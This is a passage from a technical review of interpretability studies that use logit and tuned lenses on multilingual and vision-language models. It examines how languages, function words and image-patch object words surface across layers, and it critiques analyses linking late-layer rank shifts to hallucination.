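The vocabulary may also contribute, because Llama 2 has few whole-word tokens for some languages. In the repetition task, all the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55 percent of the French words, 43 percent of the German and 13 percent of the Russian. Wendler and colleagues suggest that this is why English had a smaller lead when the model repeated Chinese words. However, English still came first when the model translated into Chinese, where the words were also single tokens, so a shortage of tokens cannot fully explain the lead.

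In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue that the answer is yes. They had four models write 720 sentences each and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the readings. For Mandarin, it appeared for 71 percent of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69 percent in Mixtral-8x22B, 55 percent in Llama-3.1-70B and 41 percent in Aya-23-35B, which had the widest range of training languages. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first. In Llama and Aya, determiners (words like "the") and prepositions rarely did.

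Schut and colleagues also tried to steer each model towards a topic by adding a vector built from example sentences. Vectors from English sentences worked better than vectors from sentences in the output language. They argue that all languages should have worked about equally well if the space were universal. But Wu and colleagues, who steered Llama 3 towards positive or negative Spanish and Chinese text, found English about as effective as the language of the text. The two studies used different models and goals, so neither result refutes the other. A model trained on far more English than other languages may also form a cleaner topic vector from English sentences, even if it later uses that vector in a shared space.

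*Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) takes the last hidden state from a prompt that translates a German word into Italian and inserts it into a prompt that translates a different word from French into Chinese. It then measures the probability of each concept in each language. If the hidden state represents a concept separately from its language, the model should respond to the second prompt with the first prompt's concept in Chinese. The paper concludes that models have language-independent concepts.

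The clearest evidence comes from models trained on other mixes of languages. In Baichuan-2, which is trained mainly on Chinese, Wu and colleagues found that English text produced Chinese readings in the middle layers. In BLOOM, which is trained on a more balanced mixture, no language dominated the middle layers, and the top tokens were mostly symbols with no clear meaning. Translations still had similar hidden states in BLOOM, so a model can share representations between languages even when the lens does not return a sensible word in any of them. This suggests that the middle layers hold a shared concept rather than an English word, and that the main training language affects which token lies nearest. These results do not separate the influence of the training text from that of the vocabulary, because developers usually choose the two together.

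### Which words settle early

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* that function words arrive early in text-only models, whereas Li and colleagues' finding about the final layer might suggest that they arrive last.

One study ran GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B on Wikipedia passages cut off at random points, and recorded the first layer at which the word the model finally predicted reached rank 1. When that word was a determiner, this happened at about layer 5 on average in Pythia and Llama 3, which both have 32 layers. For nouns, verbs and adjectives, it happened closer to layer 20. The ordering was the same when the study measured the layer after which the word stayed at rank 1.

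In Pythia's first layer, the top reading was one of the ten most frequent tokens more than 75 percent of the time, compared with about 33 percent at the output. Almost 80 percent of these early readings had changed to another token by the output. Gupta and colleagues describe this as guessing first and refining later, since common words are the best predictions when the model has little information about the context.

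Besides word class, a word's predictability probably affects how early it settles. When Pythia correctly recalled a fact with a three-token answer, the first token reached rank 1 at around layer 27, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. All three tokens belong to the same name, but the later ones are easier to predict from what the model has already written.

These numbers come from the tuned lens. The logit lens shows the opposite pattern in the early layers, where its top readings are mostly outside the thousand most frequent tokens and it gives common tokens far less probability than the final output does. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens's failure to decode early states, which seems likely.

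The tuned lens can be biased towards common words by its training, which minimises the average KL divergence from the model's final output. If an early state contained nothing useful, the best reading would be the average of all the model's final outputs. A very common token would always come first in that average, so the lens would appear to predict "the" early whenever the answer was "the". Gupta and colleagues checked that their lens gave words about the same average probability as the final layer, but a lens that ignored its input would also pass this check. A stronger check was to retrain the lens on Pythia with the influence of "the" on the training loss reduced a thousandfold. "The" remained the second most common top reading in the early layers. This suggests that the early states contain some support for "the", although training on other common words with similar vectors may also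 have raised its probability.

The middle-layer readings have some independent support. In multiple-choice tests, the tuned lens ranked the valid answers highest by about the middle of the model, and the model chose between them in the later layers. Gupta and colleagues then copied hidden states from a sentiment task into a run that called for a letter from A to D. When they copied the states at an early layer, the model still answered with a letter, but when they copied them at a late layer, it answered "positive" or "negative". The layer where the answer changed matched the lens's prediction in three of the four models, but not in Llama 3.

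### Does this contradict a late rise of function words?

It does contradict the claim that function words generally reach first place only in the final layer, at least if we trust the tuned lens. It need not contradict Li and colleagues' narrower finding, because the two studies measure different things. Gupta and colleagues start with the word that the model eventually outputs and ask when it takes first place. Li and colleagues track chosen content words at every step, including those where the next word is "a". These invented ranks for one such step would fit both findings:

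| Token | Middle layer | Penultimate layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| dog | 400 | 3 | 60 |

"A" ranks first from an early layer onward, while "dog" ranks highest at the penultimate layer. The average rank of many content words would also be highest at the penultimate layer, even if function words ranked first at every layer.

The choice of lens also matters. If the last layer raised the logit of "a" on every input, the logit lens would show a sudden rise there, but the tuned lens's learned correction would already include that rise at the penultimate layer. Gupta and colleagues therefore could not have ruled out a regular boost to function words in the last layer. Resolving the conflict would require applying both measures with both lenses to the same model. Gupta and colleagues compared the lenses only on word frequency, not on when each word class settles. The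 difference also matters for DoLa, which chooses words by comparing the final layer's scores with an earlier layer's.

The Python lists, which were read with the logit lens, are a counterexample to a late preference for function words. The function word "and" was more probable than the correct next token in the middle layers, but not in the final ones. The preference may therefore depend on the text. The final layers may raise the probability of whatever the grammar or format requires next, which is often "a" in an English description and the next item in a Python list.

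## Readings at image positions

### From a patch to a word

Researchers decode a patch into a word by taking the top-1 reading at its image position. *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) arranges these words in a grid that matches the picture and colours every cell whose word is on a list of keywords for some object. If the lens works, the cells over a dog should contain "dog" or a word close to it. Each layer has its own grid, so we can see how the words change with depth.

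The usual training never asks the model for these words. The model receives a picture, a prompt and a correct answer made of tokens t_1 to t_n, and the loss is

Loss = −(1/n) Σ log p(t_i | picture, prompt, t_1, …, t_(i−1))

The loss is summed only over the answer tokens, so it does not depend on what the output layer would return at an image patch. It is the same whether a patch showing a dog would decode to "dog" or to gibberish.

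Training shapes the hidden states at image positions only indirectly. Text positions take information from the patches through attention, so a patch's state affects the loss through the answer predicted at later positions. In a 32-layer model, a patch's state after layer 20 can still reach the answer through attention in the twelve remaining layers, but after layer 31 only one layer remains. The final layer's output at a patch has no effect on the answer, so the loss does not train the model to keep it readable.

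*Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* adds an extra loss term for each image patch. For a patch inside a box around a cat, the term is −log p(cat), where p(cat) is the probability of "cat" read from the final layer at that patch. For a patch outside the box, it is −log(1 − p(cat)). The loss inside the box pushes each patch's hidden state directly towards the vector for "cat" in the unembedding matrix.

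The paper divides the word's average score inside the box by its average over the whole picture. Ordinary fine-tuning did not improve this ratio, but adding the extra loss roughly tripled it. This fits the view that the text loss alone does little to make patches readable. The models' answers improved much less. On yes-or-no questions about which objects are present, accuracy rose from 90.0 percent with ordinary fine-tuning to 92.4 percent with the extra loss for LLaVA-1.5-7B, and from 90.5 to 93.9 percent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

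### Object words in LLaVA and Qwen2-VL

Object words appear at patches even without this extra loss. Neo and colleagues measured how often in LLaVA-1.5, using 170 photographs from COCO, a large collection with labelled objects. They chose objects about half as wide and a third as high as the picture. At each layer, they counted the patches over the object whose top reading was the name of the object's class. In the best layer for each photograph, this was true of 23.7 percent of the patches on average. The best layer was, on average, layer 25.7 of 33. (The seven-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 has 32 layers, so the count presumably includes the vectors that enter the first one.)

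The 23.7 percent figure is hard to interpret as an absolute level. Choosing the best layer separately for each photograph raises it, because no single layer would do as well on all of them, but counting only the class name as a match lowers it. In a photograph of a child in a go-kart, for example, patches on the face give "look" and "gaz" (probably the start of "gaze"), which make sense but would not count as matches for "person".

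In a photograph of a switch, some patches read as "year" and "month" in Chinese and Korean, although the tests on Llama 2 would lead us to expect English in the middle layers. In a photograph of apples, numbers that may refer to the count appeared at background patches. When Neo and colleagues replaced the input vectors at those patches with an average vector, the model's description did not change and the numbers still appeared in the readings. A word can therefore be readable at a patch even when the information behind it comes from something other than that patch's own input.

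In the same test on Qwen2-VL-2B, with 253 photographs, a much lower share of object patches matched, 6.5 percent. The best layer was 25.1 of 29 on average. Unlike LLaVA, this model had some matches in early layers, which Neo and colleagues tentatively attribute to a better adapter. They suggest that readings improve with depth in adapter-style models generally. Two models are weak evidence for this, especially since so few patches matched in Qwen2-VL-2B. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* also reports that the lens often works poorly on newer models such as Qwen2.5-VL.

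### Removing the patches that show the object

Finding "dog" at a patch would mean less if the model got its information about the dog from somewhere else. This was possible because image encoders sometimes store information about the whole picture in a few background vectors of unusual length, known as register tokens. To test this, Neo and colleagues replaced selected vectors in the language model's input with the average of the patch vectors from 50,000 other pictures, then checked whether the model could still identify the object.

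They used small objects that covered about 2 to 4 percent of the picture, and kept only photographs where the model named the object but stopped naming it once noise covered it. This excludes cases where the model could guess the object from its surroundings. The three tests were describing the picture, answering "Is there a [object] in this image?", and answering a specific question such as "What is on the bed?" The table gives the percentage of correct identifications that LLaVA-1.5 lost in each test.

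| Vectors replaced | Average number | Description | Yes or no | Specific question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object patches | 12.6 | 33 | 15 | 33 |
| Object and adjacent patches | 33.4 | 72 | 51 | 87 |
| Object and patches up to two away | 60 | 77 | 64 | 92 |
| Register tokens | 3.1 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Patches chosen by gradients | 40 | 49 | 36 | 50 |
| Random patches | 40 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Random patches | 250 | 24 | 0 | 17 |

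The most demanding baseline uses integrated gradients to estimate how much each vector contributed to the answer "Yes", then replaces the highest-scoring vectors. Replacing 40 of these did less damage than replacing an average of 33 patches on and around the object. The adjacent patches matter a great deal, probably because attention in the image encoder spreads information about the object to them. LLaVA-Phi, a related model, showed the same pattern, with larger losses of 83, 86 and 96 percent for the object and adjacent patches.

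LLaVA-1.5's percentages for the first two tests seem to come from only about 40 photographs, although Neo and colleagues had 4,318 after filtering. The percentages are all multiples of 1/39, or of 1/41 for random patches. The gap between 72 and 2 percent is large enough to support the conclusion even with so few photographs, but the smaller differences are less certain.

So the information about an object is mostly at and around its own patches. But the experiment replaces the vectors before the first layer, when they have no readable meaning, and removes everything they contain, including colour, shape and texture. It therefore does not show that the model needs the readable word. Testing that would require changing only the part of the hidden state that encodes the word, after it has become readable.

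In a second experiment, Neo and colleagues tested at which layers the model uses these patches. They blocked attention from the object and adjacent patches to the last position of the prompt, over about ten layers at a time. With attention blocked in layers 5–14, LLaVA-1.5 kept 99 percent of its performance on the specific questions. It kept 90 percent with the block in layers 11–20, 82 percent in layers 15–24 and 89 percent in layers 21–31. It still kept 67 percent when attention was blocked in every layer. Much of the information must therefore reach the last position by another route, perhaps through the words of the question.

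The most important window, layers 15–24, comes mostly before the average best layer for reading object words. The model therefore seems to take information from the patches before they are most readable, though this evidence is only suggestive because the windows are wide and overlap.

### Readings that get worse near the end

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*, divide the middle of LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose 32 layers they number from 0 to 31, into two stages. When the model is about to name a real object, it attends strongly to image positions in layers 5–26, but in layers 5–18 the words decoded at the patches have little to do with the picture. They call this first stage visual information enrichment because they think the position that produces the object's name is collecting visual information. In layers 19–26, the semantic refinement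 stage, the decoded words fit the patches. In layers 27–31, the patches tend to decode to punctuation marks or conjunctions.

This division is based mainly on readings from an example picture with three marked regions, and the paper describes the boundaries as somewhat subjective. A second measurement gives the division some support. Applying the lens to each layer's attention output gave the correct object word a low probability in layers 5–18 and a higher one in layers 19–26. But the lens may fail to decode the earlier outputs, so this does not establish that the two stages do different work.

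Jiang and colleagues compared attention to the picture for 4,397 real object words and 1,842 hallucinated ones in descriptions of 2,000 photographs. For each word, they averaged this attention over the heads in each layer and added up the averages for layers 5–18. The total was 1.70 for real objects and 1.25 for hallucinated ones. Used as a detector, it reached an AUROC of up to 74 percent, where 50 percent is chance. This was 8.8 percent better than a logit lens score, defined as the highest probability of the object's word at any image position and layer.

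Attention in layers where the patches are mostly unreadable therefore predicted hallucination better than the most favourable reading anywhere in the model. This doesn't prove that weak attention causes hallucination. Models tend to rely less on the picture as a description gets longer, so attention to the picture may be weaker for hallucinated words partly because they come later.

Jiang and colleagues also changed the attention in the middle layers by combining information from different heads. At one strength, CHAIR-S fell from 53.0 to 25.0 percent, while the F1 score, which also penalises missing objects, fell only from 76.7 to 76.1. At the next strength, CHAIR-S fell to 1.0 percent, but F1 fell to 49.3. The experiment shows that attention in these layers affects the caption, but not whether the words decoded at the patches do.

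Wei, Shi and Inoue (2024), in *Phase Diagram of Vision Large Language Models Inference*, measured how readability rises and falls across the layers of LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP. They used a larger set of pictures, with 400 from COCO and 400 from Winoground, which contains carefully matched pictures and captions. They decoded the image positions at each layer and calculated recall, the share of words in the human captions that appeared among the decoded words. Recall rose from 0.1 at layer 10 to 0.39 at layer 32, then began to fall at about layer 33.

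The text does not give the model size or total depth for this curve. If it comes from a 13-billion-parameter model with 40 layers, the peak is about 80 percent of the way through. If it comes from the seven-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, which has only 32 layers, or 33 counting the input, recall would peak at the second-to-last layer and drop only at the last. Recall is described as starting to decrease around layer 33, which fits the larger model better but does not settle which size was used.

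Wei and colleagues propose that the language model first encodes the picture and then prepares its output. Two other measurements follow a partly similar course. The similarity between image and text hidden states also rises through the later layers and then falls, and the last text position's attention to other positions drops suddenly in the last few layers. But it is unclear what "preparing the output" would mean at a patch, since the model produces no output there. A simpler possible explanation is that the late layers apply the same weights at every position. Those weights were trained to produce the next word at text positions, and they may do something similar at patches with no useful result.

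### Video

A video model receives patches from many frames, so an object can occupy hundreds of positions. In *CIRCUITPROBE*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) repeated Neo and colleagues' replacement experiment on questions about short videos. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly when the object was visible and incorrectly when it was hidden. For the video-trained LLaVA-NeXT, replacing an average of 354 object vectors lowered accuracy on open-ended questions from 100 to 17.3 percent, while replacing 500 random vectors lowered it to 93.3 percent. Replacing object vectors affected the video-trained LLaVA-OneVision less, lowering its accuracy to 60.8 percent, while replacing 500 random vectors lowered it to 89.4 percent.

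They also put the input vector for the object's name, such as "towel", at all the object's positions. Accuracy recovered from 17.3 to 82.9 percent, whereas inserting a wrong name made performance worse. The language model can therefore use a word placed at an image position. This does not show that it normally turns the patches into that word, because it could handle an inserted word and a visual vector differently.

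Zhang and colleagues conclude that the results carry over to models with 34 billion parameters, but the control results there are much less clear. Replacing 100 random vectors in the image-trained version cut accuracy on open-ended questions to 54.3 percent. On yes-or-no questions, the video-trained version fell to 1.8 percent when they replaced 13 register tokens, lower than the 11.7 percent it scored without the object's vectors. In this model at least, the drop in accuracy does not depend mainly on removing the object.

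With the lens, they measured the share of object positions whose top word was the correct concept, and the probability of that concept. Both were low in early layers, rose sharply in the middle-to-late layers and then levelled off. In the 34-billion-parameter models, the rise began at around layer 40. The two studies of still pictures reported a fall instead of this plateau.

Zhang and colleagues also followed a single position through a video of someone standing up. Words related to sitting persisted after the movement had begun and gradually gave way to words related to standing. The researchers suggest that the model describes frames one at a time and does not represent the change itself. But someone halfway out of a chair still looks partly seated, so the delay is weak evidence for this.

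In a final experiment, strengthening attention heads that draw on many frames in layers 20–25 of Qwen2.5-VL, with 16 frames, raised accuracy on a test of temporal understanding from 73.6 to 76.0 percent. In the image-trained LLaVA-OneVision, the same change in the same layers lowered accuracy from 63.6 to 62.8 percent. The layers where words become readable are therefore not reliably the best place to intervene.

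### How deep is the peak?

The studies use models of different depths, so layer numbers are comparable only as fractions of each model's depth. The table counts layers from 1 and uses the layer totals that Neo and colleagues report.

| Study | Model and release year | Result | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neo and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023) | Best match at layer 25.7 of 33 | 78% |
| Neo and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-2B (2024) | Best match at layer 25.1 of 29 | 87% |
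| Jiang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023) | Words fit patches at layers 20–27 of 32 | 63–84% |
| Wei and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 or InstructBLIP (both 2023) | Recall peaks near layer 32 | 80% if the model has 40 layers |
| Zhang and colleagues | LLaVA-NeXT-34B (2024) | Rise begins near layer 40 of 60 | 67%, then a plateau |

The penultimate layer of a 32-layer model is 97 percent of the way through. None of these results puts the peak there, except under the less likely interpretation of Wei and colleagues' curve. They support a broader rise in the middle-to-late layers, followed in LLaVA-1.5 by a decline over the last several layers. Qwen2-VL comes closest to a penultimate peak, but its best layer is two or three layers earlier on average.

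These are all older models, and three of the five rows depend on systems from 2023. The rows are not fully independent, since two of them, and possibly a third, use LLaVA-1.5. The formulas in Jiang et al. and Zhang et al. omit the final normalisation. If their code did the same, the missing learned factors could have changed which word ranked first.

Most of these measures consider only the top word, which may exaggerate the decline. If a comma overtakes "bench" at a patch, the match disappears even if "bench" is still in second place. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) gives examples from layers 26–28 of patches that read as ",", "a" or "in", but as "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck" after a direction shared by text inputs was removed. The examples suggest that object information can remain when the top word is a function word or punctuation mark, though they don't show how often this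 happens.

*Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) reports that researchers disagree about whether visual and text representations align only in the middle layers or already in the early ones. Its method finds early alignment, as does *LatentLens*, which does not use the output layer. The low match in early layers and the later rise in the table may therefore show when visual information becomes readable to the logit lens, possibly well after it first resembles text in some other way.

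None of this contradicts Li and colleagues' finding of a peak just before the final layer, which is about ranks at generation positions. But the readings at patches don't independently support that finding.

### Colours and shapes

There is less evidence for attributes than for objects. Wu and colleagues report a figure of just over 20 percent for colour words in LLaVA, close to the 23.7 percent for object names, but they used plain-colour pictures, which are a far easier case than a red car in a busy street. Neo and colleagues found "diam" for the pattern on a sweater, which shows that finer details can appear in readings from ordinary photographs, but they did not count how often this happens.

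Some attributes become readable at different depths from objects. Veikherman and colleagues compared the ranks of correct and incorrect words and found that evidence for colour, material, shape and objects generally strengthens towards the upper layers. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, however, evidence for material was already strong in early layers, while evidence for colour and objects rose sharply near the end. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, evidence for objects increased more gradually. Averaging over all content words could hide these differences.

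The prompt may also affect how strongly a patch represents an attribute. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used pictures of two overlapping shapes and asked the model to describe only the one in front or only the one behind. The study measured how far the hidden states at image positions pointed along directions for particular shapes and colours, rather than using the logit lens. In late layers, these states pointed strongly towards the shape and colour of the object the prompt had selected. The causal mask allows this only if the instruction comes before the picture. When the picture comes first, as is more common, any selection between the two objects has to happen at the text positions.

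## Readings while a caption is being written

Li and colleagues (ICML 2025) took their readings at generation positions. They found a peak before the final layer, but how much it means depends on which words they followed and how they averaged the ranks.

### The token-ranking analysis

Li and colleagues took 500 random photographs from COCO and had LLaVA-1.5 describe each one. They then gave each photograph and its description to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, and asked it to sort words into three categories:

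- Decoded genuine words appear in the description and match the picture.
- Hidden genuine words name something visible that the description leaves out.
- Hallucinated words appear in the description but have no basis in the picture.

The instructions covered objects, their properties (such as colour, number and position) and the relationships between them. GPT-4o had to give each item as a single word, and no word could appear in two lists. Suppose an image shows a brown dog lying on a red sofa, with no cat, and the model writes "A brown dog is lying on a sofa next to a cat". "Brown", "dog" and "sofa" would be decoded genuine words, "red" a hidden genuine word, and "cat" a hallucinated word. The lists may also contain some prepositions, such as "on" or "behind", because relationships had to be single words too.

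The ranks of each listed word form a grid, with layers on one axis and steps of the description on the other. If a word had several tokens, the first token stood for the whole word.

To see how the ranks in these grids change over time, Li and colleagues cut each description into three equal parts and averaged the ranks within each part, using only the last five layers. They also averaged each layer's ranks over all the steps to see how ranks change with depth.

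The paper describes two weaknesses. GPT-4o's sorting may differ from a person's, especially when the difference between genuine and hallucinated content is subtle. The ranks also become less reliable in layers further from the final one. Using only the last five layers reduces this problem, but even the penultimate layer is affected.

Li and colleagues preferred ranks to attention because a text position can collect visual information and pass it on. Low attention to the picture in a late layer may therefore only mean that the layer gets the information from a text position instead.

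### Three findings

Li and colleagues' first finding is that genuine words fall in the ranking as the description proceeds, while hallucinated words rise. They call this gradual visual information loss.

The second is early excitation. Averaged over all steps, the listed words rank best at the penultimate layer. In the paper's grid for a single photograph, the best ranks are spread over a range of layers before the final one. According to the paper, the final layer favours function words such as "this" and "a".

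The third finding is that the hidden genuine words, which the model never writes, stay at around rank 5,000 in a vocabulary of 32,000. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that models may perceive more than they express.

They repeated the analysis on Shikra, another vision-language model, and found the same decline over time and the same peak before the final layer. The rankings therefore cover two models from 2023, Shikra and LLaVA-1.5, and they describe both as having a linear adapter. Other models use a Q-Former, which condenses the picture into fewer vectors. The paper includes two of these, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, but they used them only to test a method for reducing hallucination. They still present the Shikra result as strong evidence that the patterns hold across different designs, because Shikra has a linear adapter instead of a Q-Former.

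As the paper states it, early excitation does not separate what is in the picture from what isn't, because "semantically meaningful tokens" covers all the words that GPT-4o sorted, including the hallucinated ones. Li and colleagues accept this for self-logits augmentation, the decoding method they built on the finding, which aims to promote meaningful words more than truthful ones. The curves also follow only the three categories of listed words. The paper has no curve for "a", "this" or function words as a group, so its claim about what the final layer favours has much less support than its claim about where the listed words peak.

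### Averaging over steps where the word is not due

The averages by layer include steps where the next word is a function word, so they can peak at the penultimate layer even if the final layer never suppresses a word that should come next.

In an invented example, a model writes a description in ten steps, and "dog" is the next word at only one of them. At that step, "dog" ranks first in both the penultimate and final layers. At the other nine, where the next word is something like "a", "is" or "on", it ranks 500th in the penultimate layer and 3,000th in the final layer.

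| | Penultimate layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|
| Rank at the one step where "dog" is due | 1 | 1 |
| Rank at each of the other nine steps | 500 | 3,000 |
| Average rank over ten steps | 450 | 2,700 |

The average rank of "dog" is six times better at the penultimate layer than at the final layer, yet the model writes "dog" exactly where it should. The final layer only pushed "dog" further down the ranking at steps where it would have been an error. Using the median would not help, since it is 500 at the penultimate layer and 3,000 at the final layer.

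The average can also hide a real loss. Suppose "dog" stays at rank 500 in both layers at nine of the ten steps, but falls from rank 1 to rank 3 at the step where the caption should say "dog". The model writes a different word, but the average rank changes only from 450.1 to 450.3.

Under greedy decoding, the model always writes the token that ranks first in the final layer. At the step where it writes "dog", the penultimate layer therefore can't rank "dog" any higher than the final layer does. If decoded words have a better average rank at the penultimate layer, that advantage must come from steps where the model wrote something else. We can infer this without seeing individual ranks, assuming that GPT-4o listed the word in the same form as the description and that the model used greedy decoding, as it did in the paper's later comparisons of ranks. The same argument applies to hallucinated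 words. Only a hidden genuine word could have ranked first in the penultimate layer and lower in the final layer at a step where it would have fitted.

It is clear from other work that the steps of a description differ a great deal in how much they depend on the picture. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Where It Matters*, had LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B answer questions about images, then fed each answer back to the model word by word, once with the picture and once without. For each token y_t they calculated

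Δ_t = log p(y_t | picture, prompt, earlier words) − log p(y_t | prompt, earlier words)

The earlier words are the same in both runs, so Δ_t isolates the picture's effect on that token. Δ_t was close to zero for most tokens. A small fraction of tokens, typically words for visible things, accounted for a disproportionate share of the total effect.

The same paper calculates how this affects an average of hidden states. If a fraction q of the steps carries a consistent effect v, and the effect at the other steps averages zero, the overall average is qv. With one relevant step in ten, a tenth of the effect is left. Averaging ranks is worse, because the ranks at the irrelevant steps don't average zero. In the table above, the penultimate layer's ranks for "dog" add up to 4,501, and 4,500 of that comes from the nine steps where "dog" is not the next word.

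Early excitation may still be a real effect. Li and colleagues may well have found real losses at steps where an object word was due, but their averages would look much the same without any. Separating the steps by the kind of word that comes next would show whether such losses occur. If content words fall in the final layer only where a function word is due, the final layer is doing what the grammar requires. A fall at the noun steps as well would be much better evidence that the model represented a word in earlier layers but failed to output it.

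### The decline over a caption

The fall in rank of genuine words over time has similar problems. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that, in every model it tested, objects named later in a description are more likely to be hallucinated. A hallucinated word written in the last third of a description ranks first at that step. One such step hardly changes an average over thirty steps, but the word probably also ranks well at nearby steps, while the description is on a related subject. The average rank of hallucinated words could therefore improve towards the end because that is where the model writes them. Conversely, a dog already described in the first sentence is less likely to be mentioned again.

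Hidden genuine words are the better test because the model never writes them, which avoids this problem. But the content of a description changes as it goes on. One LLaVA-1.5 description that Li and colleagues reproduce starts with a boy in a baseball uniform holding a bat and ends by calling the scene "lively and filled with anticipation". Object names are less likely to come next in a sentence about the mood, whether or not the objects are in the picture.

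Researchers could control for this by tracking, for each hidden genuine word, a word of similar frequency for an object that is neither in the picture nor in the description. If "lamp" (visible but unmentioned) and "kettle" (absent) fell by the same amount, the description would have moved away from household objects in general. If "lamp" fell further, that would suggest a loss of visual information. Li and colleagues did not use such controls.

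Some independent evidence suggests that the picture matters less as an answer gets longer. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) studied Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B, two newer models with 36 layers each. It measured the highest attention from any head to the picture for every token in a chain of reasoning. It also removed the image positions at different points in the answer and at different layers. In both measurements, the picture had the most influence in the middle layers early in the answer, and less later in the answer and in later layers.

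This fits Li and colleagues' first finding, with two reservations. First, the answers were chains of reasoning rather than descriptions, so a model might write down what it needs from the picture early on and then rely on that text. Second, a drop in influence is different from a drop in rank. In *Steer Where It Matters*, the few tokens with large values of Δ_t were spread over the whole answer, so the picture's average influence can apparently fall while particular words near the end still depend on it.

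### What rank 5,000 means

A rank of 5,000 out of 32,000 is evidence that the model registered the chair only if "chair" ranks worse for a similar photograph without one, and the paper doesn't make this comparison. The rank is within the top 16 percent, and a random token would average about 16,000, but the vocabulary is full of word fragments, symbols and pieces of other languages that would be out of place in any English description. A common noun such as "chair" should outrank most of them even with no picture.

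Ranks this far down also change a lot when the logits change slightly, because so many tokens have almost the same logit. If the 32,000 logits followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a drop of about 0.3 would move a token from rank 5,000 to rank 7,500, while moving from rank 1 to rank 10 would take a drop of about 0.6. An average of ranks counts the first move as 2,500 places and the second as nine, although only the second affects what the model writes.

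On the other hand, a hidden word with an average rank near 5,000 may still have come close to being written. A word with rank 2 at one step and 5,555 at nine others averages about 5,000. To judge whether a model recognised an object and then failed to mention it, we would learn more from the word's best rank among the steps where an object name would fit than from its average over the whole description.

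### Examples at single steps

A few papers look at single steps, mostly through examples. *VisiPruner* (2025) lists the top words at the last position of the prompt, from which the model predicts the first word of its answer. At layer 25 the list starts with "Lux" and also contains "scene". At layers 31 and 32 it starts with "The", with "In" and "All" also near the top.

This looks like early excitation, but "The" is a good way to begin an answer. "Lux" is no longer first at layer 32, though it is still among the listed words. The function words already lead at layer 31, so in this example at least, the change does not happen in the final layer alone.

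A case from *Extracting Visual Facts from Intermediate Layers for Mitigating Hallucinations* (2025) is more telling because the correct word, "motorcycle", competes with another object word, the hallucinated "truck". The probability of "motorcycle" rises sharply at layer 21 and falls at layer 31, while that of "truck" starts to rise at layer 23, peaks at layer 24 and then gradually declines. The paper also compares the model's predictions with and without the picture. The difference between them also rises at layer 21 and falls at layer 31, so "motorcycle" loses probability when the picture's influence weakens. Averages over whole descriptions cannot show that a correct object word loses probability late at a step where it was a real candidate. This is only one example, though, and "truck" also loses probability in the late layers.

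*Revealing Perception and Generation Dynamics in LVLMs* (2025) also reports correct words being overtaken, but more gradually. It applied the lens separately to the attention and feed-forward outputs. Correct words that ranked first in some of these outputs, such as "brick", usually survived to the end. In the failures, a hallucinated word never ranked first in any single output, but gained a little support from layer to layer until it overtook the correct word. This can happen without a final layer that favours grammar over content. The evidence again consists of examples, with no count of how often this happens.

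### Newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the token-ranking analysis on a newer model. Two papers test the related idea that late layers lose information about what is in the picture, and they reach different conclusions.

*Spotlight and Shadow* (2026) measured object recognition at each layer on POPE, a set of questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?". Accuracy peaked at layer 25 in LLaVA-1.5 and at layer 17 in LLaVA-NeXT, then dropped by 4.45 and 11.12 percent in deeper layers. The paper attributes the drop to language habits that override the visual signal. Because the model has to answer straight away, this test avoids steps where the object word is not due. But the answer is "yes" or "no", so the test does not measure how "dog" ranks in a description, and a late shift towards either answer could lower accuracy without any loss of information about the dog.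 The peaks are also much earlier than the penultimate layer, especially in LLaVA-NeXT.

*TruthLens* (2026) found the opposite trend. It compared the hidden states for real and hallucinated object words in three models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, using linear discriminant analysis, which finds the direction that best separates two groups. The groups became easier to separate with depth and were clearly separable at the last layer, but the output layer did not expose the difference well. The final hidden state can therefore contain information about whether a word is grounded in the picture that can't be read from the vocabulary scores.

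That is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' lay summary, which describes earlier layers as "where visual understanding is stronger". Content words can rank better at the penultimate layer without understanding being better there, and in *TruthLens* the final state separates real from hallucinated words best. Position may account for some of this separation, since hallucinated words tend to come later and a hidden state may reflect how far the description has progressed. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* found that, by several detection scores, an object tended to appear more likely to be hallucinated when it was mentioned late, even if the same object had appeared less suspect earlier in the description.

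The materials for a repeat on a newer model already exist. *Revisit What You See* (2025) had Qwen2.5-VL-7B describe 500 COCO photographs with greedy decoding, and defined a hallucinated step as one where the model names an object missing from the photograph's labels. The definition uses 80 object categories with 403 synonyms, so it doesn't require GPT-4o's judgement, although the labels may miss some visible objects. At each hallucinated step, an object name was expected and the model wrote a wrong one. Comparing the ranks of the labelled objects at the penultimate and final layers, at these steps only, would directly test whether the final layer lowers the rank of a correct word that could have been the answer.

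## Why function words may rise in the final layers

Li and colleagues suggest that the model may overemphasise grammar in its last stage, which would explain why object words rank best just before the final layer. But the same curve could have several other causes. The explanations differ most in what they predict for steps where the next word should be an object word.

### Four explanations

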